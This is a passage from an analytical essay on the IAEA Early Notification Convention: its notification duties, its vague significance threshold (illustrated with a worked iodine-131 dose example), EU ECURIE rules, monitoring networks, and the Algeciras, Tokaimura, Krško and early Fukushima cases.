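Once an accident meets the conditions, Article 2 gives the accident state two duties. It must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected, giving the nature of the accident, its time and, "where appropriate", its exact location. It must then "promptly" send any information it has that would help the affected states limit the consequences. It can contact these states directly or through the IAEA.

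Separating the initial notification from the details is sensible, because a government can send the notification before it knows how much radioactive material is escaping. But neither "forthwith" nor "promptly" sets a deadline in hours, and it is unclear when the time starts to run. The duty arises "in the event of an accident", which suggests counting from the accident itself, yet a government can't pass on news that a plant director has kept from it. The Convention does not oblige states to make their operators report accidents to them, so that reporting depends on national law.

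Article 5 lists the details to send:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility or activity involved
- the cause, "assumed or established", and how the accident is likely to develop
- the quantity, composition, physical and chemical form and effective height of the release, and how it will probably behave over time
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of environmental monitoring
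- protective measures that the state has taken or planned outside the site.

A forecaster in a neighbouring country could use most of this information immediately. The height of the release matters because winds high up can blow in a different direction from winds at ground level. Moser reports that the Chernobyl explosion threw material about 1,500 metres into the air. Knowing about protective measures, such as the evacuation of a town, also shows neighbours how seriously the accident state takes the accident, whatever it has told them about the release.

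The accident state must provide only the data "as then available" to it. It therefore cannot withhold a message because some data is missing, and it must supplement the information "at appropriate intervals" until the emergency ends. But the Convention does not expressly require any state to take measurements, so a state that has few instruments or chooses not to measure can comply while sending very little.

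States that receive the details may use them freely unless the accident state provided them in confidence. That exception probably makes governments more willing to share facts about, for example, a naval reactor. It could also leave a neighbouring health ministry unable to publish the figures behind its advice that farmers keep their cows indoors. The exception covers only the details, so a state cannot use it to keep the accident itself secret.

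An affected State Party can also ask for more information or for consultations, and Article 6 requires the accident state to respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable". This duty applies only to a state that is already "providing information", so a state that stays silent may breach its duty to notify but has no duty under Article 6 to answer questions. If the Convention had been in force when the Swedish embassy asked its questions in Moscow on 28 April 1986, Article 6 would not have required an answer, because the Soviet government had not yet provided any information.

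### The IAEA as a relay

The IAEA's main job under the Convention is to relay information. When it receives a notification, it must immediately inform all States Parties, all its own member states, any other state that may be affected, and relevant international organizations. It sends the more detailed information only to the parties, members and organizations that ask for it.

The Convention makes the round-the-clock contact points of the 1985 guidelines compulsory and requires the IAEA to have one of its own, because a warning is of little use if nobody is there to receive it. Parties must promptly report changes in their contact details, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date.

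The Convention gives the IAEA no power to demand information, send inspectors to the site or check what a state has told it. If a government reports that a release is small, the IAEA must relay that message even if its staff doubt it, and it has nothing to relay if the government doesn't report.

### Hard cases

Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located". Moser concludes that this includes all reactors, fixed or mobile, civil or military, so a submarine's reactor would be covered. The duty to notify falls on the state that owns the ship or, if the ship is privately owned, on the state where it is registered.

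The condition about borders is harder to apply. If a visiting submarine leaked in a foreign harbour, the material would escape inside the country it harmed and might never cross a border. A government reading the condition literally could claim that this was not a transboundary release. The claim is weak, because the drafters also listed spacecraft, whose debris does not reach another country over a land border either.

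Nuclear weapons are not on the treaty's list, so an accident with one is covered only by Article 3, which is optional, and by the promises that the five nuclear-weapon states made alongside it. Some other governments tried to hold them to those promises. In a declaration recorded with its 1988 ratification, India called the Convention "defective" for not making notification of weapons accidents mandatory. It said it was ratifying anyway "in view of the solemn assurances" of the five states, and that its policy was to treat public declarations of state policy as equal in validity to other international commitments. Egypt and Sri Lanka also declared that they read the treaty's scope in light of those promises.

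The United Kingdom repeated its promise in a written declaration when it ratified the treaty in 1990. It declared that it "would in practice notify" accidents to military facilities or equipment that had or might have the same consequences abroad. With this wording, the United Kingdom stated an intention but did not accept a duty.

Hospitals and factories use sealed capsules of caesium-137 and similar substances. Suppose a thief sells a caesium capsule as scrap, a steelworks melts it, and caesium escapes through the chimney. The Convention's list of facilities and activities does not include steelworks, but it does include the use, storage and disposal of industrial and medical radioisotopes. A source lost through careless storage arguably still falls within those activities, so the better reading is that the Convention covers the accident. The significance condition would be harder to meet,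 because a single source holds little material compared with a reactor, and a detectable trace in another country may not give anyone a dose worth acting on.

Some satellites carry a small reactor, while others generate electricity from the heat of decaying radioisotopes. Article 1 covers both, since it includes reactors "wherever located" and names radioisotope generators. Moser assigns the duty to notify to the launching state, which can be the state that launches the object, has it launched, or provides the territory or installation for the launch. More than one government may therefore qualify, and Article 1 does not specify which of them should send the warning.

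Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the treaty covers sabotage. It has no clause on deliberate acts, and in everyday speech an explosion that somebody caused on purpose is not an accident. But the treaty's purpose is to limit radiation doses abroad, and a deliberate release can be just as harmful as an accidental one. Moser defines an accident by its sudden harmful effect and considers it irrelevant whether anyone could have foreseen it. This definition supports covering sabotage but doesn't settle the question.

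In practice, the IAEA plans for both accidents and deliberate acts. Three of its lawyers write in the same joint volume that the 2004 edition of its operations manual covers emergencies of both kinds. The IAEA's (2025) plan for revising its emergency requirements also applies them whatever the cause, including a "nuclear security event". These documents help officials respond, but they cannot extend a duty that states accepted only for accidents.

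If a reactor loses cooling and a release is likely, the duty to notify can arise before any radioactive material escapes, and it remains even if the operators later save the core. If they restore cooling before a release becomes likely, the Convention does not require notification, even if the core came within minutes of melting. Other countries with the same type of reactor would want to hear about such a near miss for its safety lessons rather than to warn their own people.

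### One release measured against three yardsticks

An example shows how much depends on the phrase "radiological safety significance". Suppose a reactor releases one petabecquerel (a million billion becquerels) of iodine-131 over three hours on a dry June day, less than a thousandth of the amount that escaped at Chernobyl. The wind blows at 18 kilometres an hour towards a town 100 kilometres away, across a border, so the plume arrives after about five and a half hours.

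The calculation below estimates the dose to a one-year-old child in the town if nobody takes any precautions. It leaves out caesium and other substances, which would raise the dose somewhat in a real accident. It uses round, plausible values for how the plume spreads and how iodine moves from grass to milk, and real values could easily differ by a factor of three.

1. *Air.* The plume is about 20 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep when it reaches the town. At this wind speed, 100 million cubic metres of air pass every second, so each cubic metre holds about 930 becquerels.
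2. *Breathing.* The child breathes about 0.65 cubic metres of air in three hours and inhales some 600 becquerels. At 0.072 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) per becquerel, the dose is about 0.04 millisieverts.
3. *Ground.* If iodine settles at 2 millimetres a second, it leaves about 20,000 becquerels on each square metre.
4. *Milk.* Grass holds 30 per cent of that. A cow that grazes 80 square metres a day swallows 480,000 becquerels, and about 0.5 per cent of this appears in each litre of milk, or 2,400 becquerels.
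5. *Drinking.* The child drinks 0.7 litres a day. The iodine in the milk halves every five days, so the total intake equals about 7.2 days at the starting level (5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), or 12,000 becquerels. At 0.18 microsieverts each, the dose is about 2.2 millisieverts.

Breathing adds only 0.04 millisieverts, so the total is still about 2.2 millisieverts, close to what a person receives from natural background radiation in a year. Nearly all of the child's dose comes from milk. If the same release happened in January, with the cows indoors on stored feed, the child would receive only the dose from breathing. If it rained in June and ten times as much iodine ended up on the grass, the dose would be about 22 millisieverts.

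A government looking for a measure of significance has at least three to choose from. The usual limit on public exposure from the normal operation of nuclear sites is 1 millisievert a year. The IAEA's 2015 requirements for emergencies set criteria of 10 millisieverts in the first year for restricting food and drink, and 100 millisieverts in the first week for urgent measures such as sheltering and evacuation. The IAEA does not expect to change these values in its planned revision. None of the three was written to define the Convention's threshold, but an official could reasonably cite any of them.

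| Conditions | Child's dose (millisieverts) | Above the public limit? | Above the food criterion? | Above the criterion for sheltering and evacuation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, cows indoors | 0.04 | No | No | No |
| June, dry | 2.2 | Yes | No | No |
| June, rain on the town | 22 | Yes | Yes | No |

If crossing the yardstick makes notification compulsory, the accident state must report the dry June release under the public limit, but not under either of the emergency criteria. With rain, the food criterion also requires a report. The sheltering and evacuation criterion never does. (The IAEA has a separate criterion for iodine tablets, 50 millisieverts to the thyroid in the first week. The rainy case would exceed it because of the milk, though it would be simpler to stop children drinking the milk.)

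The same problem appears if the weather stays dry and the size of the release changes. The smallest release a government would have to report is about 0.45 petabecquerels under the public limit, 4.6 under the food criterion and roughly 70 under the sheltering and evacuation criterion. The largest is about 160 times the smallest.

The neighbouring government may also act well before the accident state thinks it has reason to. Milk with 2,400 becquerels per litre exceeds both the IAEA's cautious screening level for food after a reactor accident, 1,000 becquerels of iodine-131 per kilogram, and the European Union's post-accident limit of 500 for ordinary dairy produce. Officials on one side of the border could therefore be discarding milk while officials on the other side called the release insignificant because the projected dose was 2.2 millisieverts.

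The criterion for sheltering and evacuation is the hardest of the three to defend. The Convention's stated purpose is to minimize consequences in other countries, and a government can prevent most of the dose in this example by keeping cows off the grass, long before anyone needs to evacuate. A release is better treated as significant if the neighbour could do something useful about it. That would make the June release notifiable whether or not it rained. Even under the food criterion, the word "could" favours notification, because an official deciding at the moment of release doesn't know whether it will rain 100 kilometres away that afternoon.

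### For and against leaving the threshold vague

The example also partly supports the drafters, because no single figure for release size would have worked well. A release of one petabecquerel produced doses that differed by a factor of 500 depending on cows and rain. A limit on the dose abroad would fit the purpose better, but the accident state would have to calculate that dose from a release it probably could not measure and from facts about another country's farms. Notification that waited for this calculation would often come after the plume had arrived.

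A fixed number can also encourage evasion. An operator who estimates a release at 90 per cent of the limit has a reason to stop estimating. Under a test based on what "could" happen, that operator's uncertainty is a reason to warn. Scientists also revise their views about radiation, and governments can update a number in guidance more easily than one in a treaty.

Numerical thresholds work for some kinds of accident reporting. The *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*, an annex to the European Union's law on chemical accidents, require a report if, for example, an accident involves at least 5 per cent of a listed quantity of a dangerous substance, kills someone, or puts six people at the site in hospital for at least 24 hours. Anyone can check these facts afterwards. But member states have up to a year to file the report, which is meant to help prevent future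 accidents. A state that must warn its neighbours about a drifting plume has to do so before it knows how many people have been hurt.

Norbert Pelzer, a specialist in nuclear law, argues in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume that Article 1 is vague and leaves the accident state to decide whether it applies, so the Convention creates obligations "for the willing only". Willing governments would probably have warned their neighbours anyway, while those for which the treaty was most needed can use Article 1 as a loophole. He thinks the Soviet Union would probably have stayed silent even if the Convention had existed in April 1986, and that Article 1 would have given it the discretion to do so.

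Pelzer is convincing about how a secretive government would behave, but less convincing about what it would have the right to do. The conditions in Article 1 depend on whether a release has crossed or may cross a border and whether it could matter there, not on what the accident state decides. The accident state applies them first because it has the facts, but others can later judge whether it applied them honestly. Once the Soviet leaders knew that the plume had reached Vilnius, they could not honestly have concluded, under the words "may" and "could", that other countries had nothing to worry about.

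It is hard in practice to prove that a government has misapplied the test. An affected state would need to know what the accident state knew and when, and the Convention gives it no right to those records. It could use the treaty's dispute procedure, but many parties have opted out of the binding part. A government that wants to stay silent can therefore usually find a defensible criterion for doing so, and a vaguer standard makes it less embarrassing to be caught in breach.

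Some governments wanted a broader duty to notify. When Italy ratified in 1990, it declared that states should notify every accident, including those with consequences only on their own territory. Saudi Arabia had made a similar statement when it joined in 1989. A duty to report everything would remove the excuse that a release seemed too small, but it would also make serious warnings harder to pick out from minor ones unless states marked them clearly.

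Pelzer ultimately defends the Convention as what 62 states could achieve during the Cold War. A loose treaty gives the parties a firmer legal basis than the earlier customary law. Article 9 encourages them to make more detailed agreements with each other, and Article 10 preserves their rights and duties under existing ones. Neighbours can therefore agree on exact trigger levels, as the Swedish expert had suggested in 1986. This helps a country next to a reactor more than one a thousand kilometres away, which may have no such agreement with the state where the accident happens.

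In 1986, Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed that emergency measures at home, such as an evacuation, should also trigger notification. This rule would have kept the flexible wording while giving states less room to stay silent. Some warnings would have been unnecessary, since an evacuation doesn't prove that a plume will cross a border, but they would have done neighbours very little harm. A neighbour that isn't warned can miss the only hours in which sheltering works.

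### Who has joined

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to the convention, comprising 132 states, Euratom (the European Union's atomic energy community), the World Health Organization, the World Meteorological Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization. The IAEA counted 133 parties in November 2023, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025.

The list marks 31 parties with at least one nuclear power plant in operation, among them the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan and Iran. That is effectively every country that generates nuclear power. Some of them ratified more than a decade after the convention was adopted, including Belgium in 1999 and Iran in 2000.

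Many of the states that are not parties are small or have no nuclear industry, but they can still lie downwind of another country's reactors. Azerbaijan, for example, is not a party, though it borders Armenia and Iran, which both run nuclear power plants. Because Azerbaijan is an IAEA member, the Agency must still pass on to it any notification the Agency receives, but Azerbaijan would have no right under Article 6 to question the state where the accident happened. Six states signed but never ratified: Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Holy See, North Korea, Sierra Leone and Sudan.

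North Korea is the most important non-party because it has reactors and nuclear weapons. When it signed in 1986, it declared that it would apply the Convention provisionally "in view of the urgency of the question of nuclear safety". The declaration still appears in the treaty's records, but few governments would rely on it. The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* marks North Korea as a non-member of the Agency, so the country lacks the regular working contact with the Agency that other states have.

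Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities of its own and borders a non-party with an active nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to investigate whether and how to set up a radiation monitoring system. This is the only article that offers a state some protection when its neighbour has not joined the treaty. It does not help with North Korea, whose only land neighbours, China, Russia and South Korea, all have nuclear programmes of their own.

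## The alert system built on the treaty and its first tests, 1987 to 2010

Each party to the Convention must keep a contact point that is available at all hours, but that office can pass on only the information it receives. A warning starts with the plant's operators and goes through several other offices before it reaches people abroad who can take protective measures, such as bringing cows indoors. The IAEA sets out the international part of this route in its *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication*, whose 2019 edition replaced one from 2012.

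### How a notification travels

1. *The plant.* Shift staff compare what they see with a list of conditions drawn up in advance, such as a loss of cooling or a high reading in the containment. If a condition is met, they declare an emergency of the matching class.
2. *The national authorities.* The operator alerts local officials, who may have to protect people nearby, and the national nuclear regulator.
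3. *The contact point.* The government's contact point sends a message to the IAEA and to states that may be affected. The manual divides this job between a warning point, which must always be able to receive a message, and an authority entitled to send one in the government's name. One office can do both.
4. *The IAEA.* A duty officer at the Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna checks with the sender that the message is genuine, and then passes it to the contact points of other states.
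5. *The receiving states.* Each contact point alerts its own radiation, health and farming authorities, which decide what to do.

The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, helps forecast the path of a plume, and several national weather centres have agreed to compute it when the IAEA asks. If the size of the release is unknown, they assume a nominal value of one becquerel. Their maps then show where the material is heading and how much it will thin out on the way. A radiation authority can multiply the mapped values by the actual size of the release once that is known.

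The IAEA's safety requirements define five emergency classes:

- A *general emergency* calls for urgent measures to protect people outside the site, because a serious release has begun or the risk of one is substantial.
- A *site area emergency* calls for protective measures on the site and preparations close to it.
- A *facility emergency* endangers people on the site but nobody outside.
- An *alert* means that something has reduced the plant's safety, or may have, and that staff need to find out more.
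- The last class covers everything that does not happen at a classified plant, such as a lost radioactive source or a transport accident.

These classes help states judge whether the duty to notify has arisen, a difficulty the drafters of the Convention left open. Staff can declare a general emergency because the core has lost its cooling, without measuring a release or predicting the dose in another country. A general emergency at a reactor near a border is therefore strong evidence that the duty has arisen. It isn't conclusive, because the class depends on what people near the plant need, and it is weaker evidence when the plant is far from any border.

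National rules usually set the tightest deadlines. In the United States, a reactor operator has 15 minutes to recognize and declare an emergency once the readings are available, another 15 to notify state and local authorities, and at most an hour from the declaration to notify the federal regulator. Because these deadlines run from the readings or the declaration rather than from the accident, the warning will still be late if staff misread their instruments, as they did at Chernobyl, even when everyone further along the chain acts within minutes.

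The manual is only guidance, so a state doesn't break the Convention merely by answering more slowly than it recommends. The manual may still matter legally, because if governments prepare for years to send a first message within hours, a state that takes two days will find it hard to argue that it acted "forthwith".

### From telex to a web portal

In the first years the IAEA relied on telex, fax and telephone, along with the network that weather services use to exchange observations. A duty officer who faxes more than a hundred offices has to deal with busy lines and changed numbers, and can't easily tell who has read the message.

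The Agency later moved the traffic to two websites, and officials had to watch both. One carried messages under the notification and assistance conventions, and the other carried reports of events that governments had rated for severity. According to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*, the Agency began developing a single replacement in 2009 and launched it in June 2011, while still responding to the Fukushima accident. Denis Flory, then the IAEA's head of nuclear safety and security, said that states in an emergency needed "a single, secure, straight-forward system". The replacement is called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE).

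Only officials whom a government or international organization has designated can log in, and their role determines what they may see. The IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication* puts the number of registered users at more than 1,400, from over 150 member states and 19 intergovernmental organizations. (The 20 years must include the earlier websites.)

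USIE is open to many more events than the Convention covers, including minor incidents and those related to security, so a government that posts a message there has not necessarily given notification under Article 2. Officials can more easily share information early because they do not first have to decide whether a release "could be of radiological safety significance". However, it is then harder to determine whether a state believed it was obliged to report or did so voluntarily.

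Restricting access to the site also leads officials to post events they only partly understand sooner than they would announce them publicly, but people downwind learn of these events only if their own government tells them.

### The European Community's simpler trigger

Before Chernobyl, a 1980 European Community directive already required member states, "when the circumstances so require", to urgently notify neighbouring members and the Commission, the Community's executive, of any accident that exposed the population to radiation. The directive did not define those circumstances, and it did not require the Soviet Union to warn member states of an accident at a Soviet reactor.

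Ministers replaced this formula with a more practical one in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements* (1987), which is still in force. The system built on it is called ECURIE, for European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange. When a member state decides to take widespread measures to protect its public in a radiological emergency, it must "forthwith" notify the Commission and the member states likely to be affected, and give its reasons. Whenever possible, it should notify them before it acts.

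This is close to the test that Italy, Austria and Switzerland had failed to get into the Convention sixteen months earlier. It is easier to apply than "radiological safety significance" because an official only needs to know what his own government has decided. Such a decision is also made at a specific time and usually leaves a written record, so other governments can easily check whether the warning came on time.

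The ministers kept some vague wording. The protective measures must follow an accident with a "significant" release, actual or likely, or the detection of abnormal radioactivity that is likely to harm public health in the state concerned. But a government that has already taken such measures, for example by telling people to close their windows, would find it hard to argue that the release was insignificant.

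The Community's rule also places duties on countries that had no part in the accident, whereas the Convention gives a downwind state only rights. A member that detects dangerous levels of radioactivity from elsewhere and decides to restrict milk must notify the others. States that receive a warning must report their response and their measurements in food, drinking water and the environment. In the earlier example of a reactor releasing a petabecquerel of iodine, officials who ordered a widespread ban on local milk would have had to tell the Commission even if the accident state thought the release too small to report.

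The details to be reported follow the Convention's list almost word for word, but also include measurements of food, animal feed and drinking water, and the steps taken to inform the public. The Commission must immediately forward what it receives to every other member, and do the same with any news of nuclear accidents or significant rises in radioactivity outside the Community. The Council of the European Communities also required round-the-clock contact points and regular tests of the procedures. Some states outside the Union, including Switzerland, have since joined.

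The main objection is that the trigger depends on the accident state acting to protect its own people. If officials delay an evacuation to avoid alarm, they also delay the duty to warn other countries. Governments have a strong reason not to do this, because their own citizens would be the first to suffer, but the Soviet leadership did it for more than a day in 1986. The Community's decision also doesn't cover a release that drifts away from the country it came from. If the wind is blowing out to sea, a coastal plant might contaminate another country's pasture without giving its own government any reason to act. The Convention does cover that case, and the decision leaves members' duties under the Convention unchanged.

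In 2001 the Commission added a voluntary ECURIE information message for smaller events, alongside the ECURIE alert, which is an emergency notification under the Community's rules. According to WordDisk's *ECURIE*, an undated encyclopedia entry, there have been more than 20 information messages since 2001, roughly one a year if the entry is fairly recent.

### Why a severity rating is not a notification

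News reports of nuclear accidents usually give a level on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and events with no safety significance are rated 0. Officials rate an event by its effects on people and the environment, whether radioactive material got past the barriers inside the plant, and how many safety systems were left to prevent something worse.

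The scale is for explaining events to the public. States are asked to report events at level 2 or above to the IAEA within 24 hours, along with lower-rated events that attract attention abroad, but taking part is voluntary. The country where the event happened chooses the rating, often provisionally, and may change it months later.

A rating is also of little use to a forecaster, because it doesn't include the wind direction, the release height or any information about evacuations. Nor does it show whether material has crossed a border. An accident that kills workers can be rated high without contaminating anything outside the site, and material from an event with a very low rating can reach several countries. A government that publishes a rating within a day has informed the public, but it may still have to warn its neighbours.

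### Practising

The IAEA tests the system in Convention Exercises (ConvEx), which have three levels. First-level exercises check whether contact points are available, and one version gives them 30 minutes to respond to a test message. At the second level, officials practise particular tasks, such as filling in the reporting forms or arranging help. Every few years a country hosts a full third-level exercise, in which participants respond to a simulated emergency for a day or two as they would to a real one.

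Romania hosted such an exercise in May 2005, based on an imaginary accident at its Cernavodă plant. It involved 62 states and eight international organizations. Mexico hosted the next in July 2008. More states have joined later exercises, including 82 in one run from Hungary in 2017 and over 75 in another at Cernavodă in 2025.

Turnout at the big exercises is a weak measure of readiness, because states volunteer and know roughly when the exercise will happen, so the least prepared can stay away. The short tests are more informative because a contact point left unstaffed on a Sunday night will fail them. But every exercise starts with a government that has recognized the accident and is willing to report it, so none tests the part of the system that failed in 1986.

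### Monitoring networks

Instruments can detect a release whether or not anyone reports it. After Chernobyl, many European governments built or enlarged networks of automatic gamma detectors, and Germany has well over a thousand of them. The detectors measure the outdoor dose rate around the clock and can raise an alarm within minutes. The European Commission collects readings, most of them hourly, from about 5,500 stations in some 39 countries and puts them on a public map. The Euratom treaty of 1957 already required member states to monitor their air, water and soil and pass on the results.

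Gamma detectors react only to fairly large amounts of radioactive material. Rain raises natural radiation near the ground by washing radioactive decay products of radon out of the air, so a rise of less than about 10 nanosieverts (billionths of a sievert) an hour is hard to distinguish from the effect of a shower. A passing radioactive cloud would need about 100 becquerels of caesium-137 per cubic metre to cause a 10-nanosievert rise in the hourly rate.

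Air filters are far more sensitive. A pump draws air through a filter for a day or a week, and a laboratory then measures which radioactive substances are on it. Good stations can detect a millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre. But the results arrive days later, so filters are more useful for explaining a release than for warning of one. European laboratories that do this work have exchanged unusual findings since the 1980s through an informal group called the Ring of Five, named after the number of countries that started it.

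The most widely spread filter stations belong to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which looks for secret nuclear explosions. Its plan is for 80 radionuclide stations, half of them also able to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that filters don't catch. Spread evenly over the globe, 80 stations would be about 2,500 kilometres apart. A standard station collects particles for a day, lets short-lived natural radioactivity decay for a second day and measures the filter on the third. The stations have never served as a public alarm. Their data go to states that have signed the test ban treaty.

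Scientists trace a release detected on filters much as the Swedes did in 1986, using the mixture of substances and the computed path of the air. Readings from several stations usually narrow the source to a region hundreds of kilometres across. If that region contains only one likely facility, the attribution may be convincing. If it contains several, or if hospitals and factories also use the substance, only the country concerned can confirm the source. Xenon-133 is especially hard to attribute because plants that produce medical isotopes release it routinely.

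Monitoring networks also cannot detect an accident until radioactive material escapes from the plant. If a reactor has lost its cooling but the containment holds, instruments in neighbouring countries show nothing. In the hours when a warning would be most valuable, those countries depend entirely on the state that has the reactor to provide it.

### Three early tests

The events at Algeciras, Tokaimura and Krško tested different parts of this system. The delays below are counted from the event itself.

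| | Algeciras, Spain | Tokaimura, Japan | Krško, Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Probably 30 May 1998 | 30 September 1999, 10:35 a.m. | 4 June 2008, soon after 3 p.m. |
| First detection | Air filters abroad, exposed from early June; the company itself on 9 June | Alarms in the plant, at once | Plant instruments, at once |
| First official notice abroad | In the days after 9 June | The same day | 5:38 p.m. |
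| Notification delay | At least 10 days | Hours | About 2½ hours |
| Did material cross a border? | Yes | Not in amounts that mattered | No, nothing escaped |
| Treated as an Article 2 notification? | Apparently not | No | No |

The accident at Algeciras almost exactly matched the hard case of the caesium capsule in the scrap. The Acerinox steelworks near the city melted a caesium-137 source that had arrived unnoticed among scrap metal. Some of the caesium escaped through the chimney, and the rest collected in the dust of the furnace filters. Instruments at the works did not detect it. The company found out only on 9 June, when a lorry that had carried some of the dust away set off a radiation detector at the gate. The company then told the Spanish regulator.

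By that time the caesium had drifted over southern France, northern Italy, Switzerland and beyond. Filters in the worst affected places had up to a thousand times the usual amount, though the usual amount is tiny. At about two thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre, the cloud was some 50,000 times too weak to set off a gamma alarm. A person who breathed it for three days received a dose of around one nanosievert, which natural background radiation delivers in about 15 seconds. The filters contained no caesium-134, so the laboratories could tell that no reactor was involved, but they couldn't tell which of southern Europe's many steelworks and factories to call.

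Spain informed the IAEA and the European Commission over the following days. It does not seem to have considered this a notification under Article 2, and it had a good case. On the better reading, the Convention's list of activities covered the source, and the release crossed several borders, but a dose of a nanosievert has no radiological safety significance by any of the usual criteria. The Community's decision did not apply either, since Spain had no reason to take widespread protective measures. The ten-day delay before the regulator heard of the release therefore broke neither rule. For most of that time Spain didn't know about the release, so a stricter treaty would not have helped, but a working detector at the scrapyard gate would have. Lost production, cleaning and waste cost the company about 26 million dollars, and scrap dealers and steelworks have since installed many more detectors.

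The accident at Tokaimura caused far more harm, almost all of it within a few hundred metres. Workers at JCO's small fuel plant were preparing uranium for an experimental reactor and, to save time, poured the solution from buckets into a tank that was not designed for it. They had put in about 16 kilograms of uranium, against a limit of 2.4, when a chain reaction began. It continued on and off for some 20 hours, until other workers drained the cooling water that surrounded the tank and reflected neutrons back into the solution. Two of the three men nearest the tank died of radiation sickness within seven months.

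JCO told the Japanese government about the accident at 11:19 a.m., 44 minutes after it began. At 3 p.m. the village mayor began evacuating about 160 people from within 350 metres of the plant, and at 10:30 p.m. the prefecture told some 310,000 people within ten kilometres to stay indoors. The IAEA learned of the accident from news reports and asked Tokyo for confirmation, which it received the same day. Japan rated the accident level 4 on the International Nuclear Event Scale.

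Japan did not treat the accident as notifiable, and on the Convention's terms it was probably right. The danger came from neutrons and gamma rays that passed through the walls and faded out over a kilometre or two. Only a little radioactive gas escaped, and the nearest foreign coast was about a thousand kilometres away. Under a rule like the Community's, the order to stay indoors would have counted as a widespread measure, so a duty to notify might have arisen about twelve hours after the accident. Japan could still have disputed that the release was significant. The accident posed little danger to people in other countries, but embassies had citizens in the area and newspapers around the world were asking what had happened, so an early message from Tokyo would have been worth sending whether or not a treaty required it.

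At Krško, a reactor close to Slovenia's border with Croatia, cooling water began leaking from the reactor's main circuit into the containment building. The operators shut the reactor down in the normal way, and nothing escaped from the building. Slovenia notified the European Commission through ECURIE. The Commission recorded the message at 5:38 p.m., alerted every other member and published a statement that evening.

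No rule had required an alert. The Community's requirement did not apply because Slovenia had no reason to take measures to protect the public, and the Convention's did not apply because there was no release and none was likely. The voluntary information message, available since 2001, was designed for events like this. Because the message went out as an alert instead, the leak was the top story on television bulletins across Europe, though Slovenia later rated it 0 on the event scale.

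Slovenia also warned its neighbours directly, but its officials used the wrong form, so Austria, among others, received a message describing the event as an exercise. The Slovenian regulator apologized and sent a correction, and the Austrian environment minister, whose government had long opposed the plant, complained publicly. The mistake did no harm because there was no plume. In a real release, a neighbour that believed the first message could have taken no action until the correction arrived an hour or two later.

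Even so, the delay of two and a half hours was by far the shortest that can be documented for the three events, and Slovenia was reporting an event it didn't have to report. Governments could conclude from the publicity that followed that they should wait longer next time. The simpler remedies were clerical changes, such as exercise forms that nobody can mistake for real ones and a message type that lets officials report a small event early without setting off an alert.

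## Fukushima, weak enforcement and the attempt to strengthen the treaty, 2011 to 2015

An earthquake off north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency power supplies. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down over the next few days, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes. No accident since Chernobyl had released as much radioactive material, so Fukushima was the Convention's first full test at a power station.

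### What Japan told the IAEA on 11 March

TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, reported the loss of power to the Japanese government at 3:42 p.m. local time. In the same minute, the IAEA's seismic safety centre told the Agency's duty officer in Vienna about the earthquake and warned of possible damage at four nuclear plants. The Director General's report to the Board of Governors, IAEA (2011), includes a log of what followed, and Buglova, in *IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre*, adds a few entries from her time as head of that centre.

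| Time since the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|
| 56 minutes | TEPCO reports the loss of power; the IAEA hears of the earthquake |
| 1 hour 35 minutes | The IAEA telephones Japan's contact point, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) |
| 2 hours 20 minutes or 2 hours 59 minutes | NISA's first message, which mentions only the Onagawa plant, further north |
| 3 hours 53 minutes | The IAEA asks weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi |
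| 3 hours 59 minutes | NISA's second message, the first to name Fukushima Daiichi |
| 4 hours 17 minutes | The Japanese government declares a nuclear emergency |
| 4 hours 53 minutes | The IAEA faxes a request for details, including the emergency class |

(The log has two conflicting times for the first message.)

NISA notified the IAEA about Fukushima Daiichi roughly four hours after the earthquake and three hours after TEPCO told the government that the plant had lost power, a far shorter delay than in 1986. The notification came 18 minutes before the government declared an emergency and nine or ten hours before radiation began to rise at the plant gate. But the IAEA had made the first call, and NISA had left the plant out of its first message, although TEPCO had already reported that it could not confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors.

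Early that evening in Japan, the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011) reported, based on information from NISA, that the plant was on heightened alert, that the reactors had shut down and that nobody had detected a release. All of this was true, but later analyses suggest that the fuel in reactor 1 had begun to melt about two hours earlier.

### A voluntary report of a major accident

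The IAEA treated Japan's information as a report under Article 3, the optional clause for accidents outside the scope of Article 1. But Japan was reporting the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl, and nuclear reactors are the first item on Article 1's list of facilities and activities.

Japan had a reasonable case on the facts. The nearest foreign territory was more than 800 kilometres away, the wind mostly blew out to sea, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation later estimated that average doses outside Japan in the first year were below 0.01 millisieverts. Doses that small have no radiological safety significance abroad by any of the usual criteria.

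But nobody knew this on 12 March, and the test is what a release *could* do. Three reactor cores and several pools of used fuel were in danger, and the wind could have changed. Article 1 is better read as applying by the time the first reactor building exploded that afternoon, and probably by the evening before.

The choice of clause made little difference to the flow of messages, because the IAEA runs its emergency system the same way whether or not a state invokes the Convention. It mattered more for other countries' rights, because a state that volunteers information under Article 3 has no duty under the Convention to send details or answer questions. South Korea or Russia could therefore ask Japan for more information but had no right to an answer.

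### How complete the data were

Japan sent a large amount of information. By early June the IAEA had published more than 950 Japanese messages on its restricted website. Its summaries of the situation grew from one page to 24 by late June.

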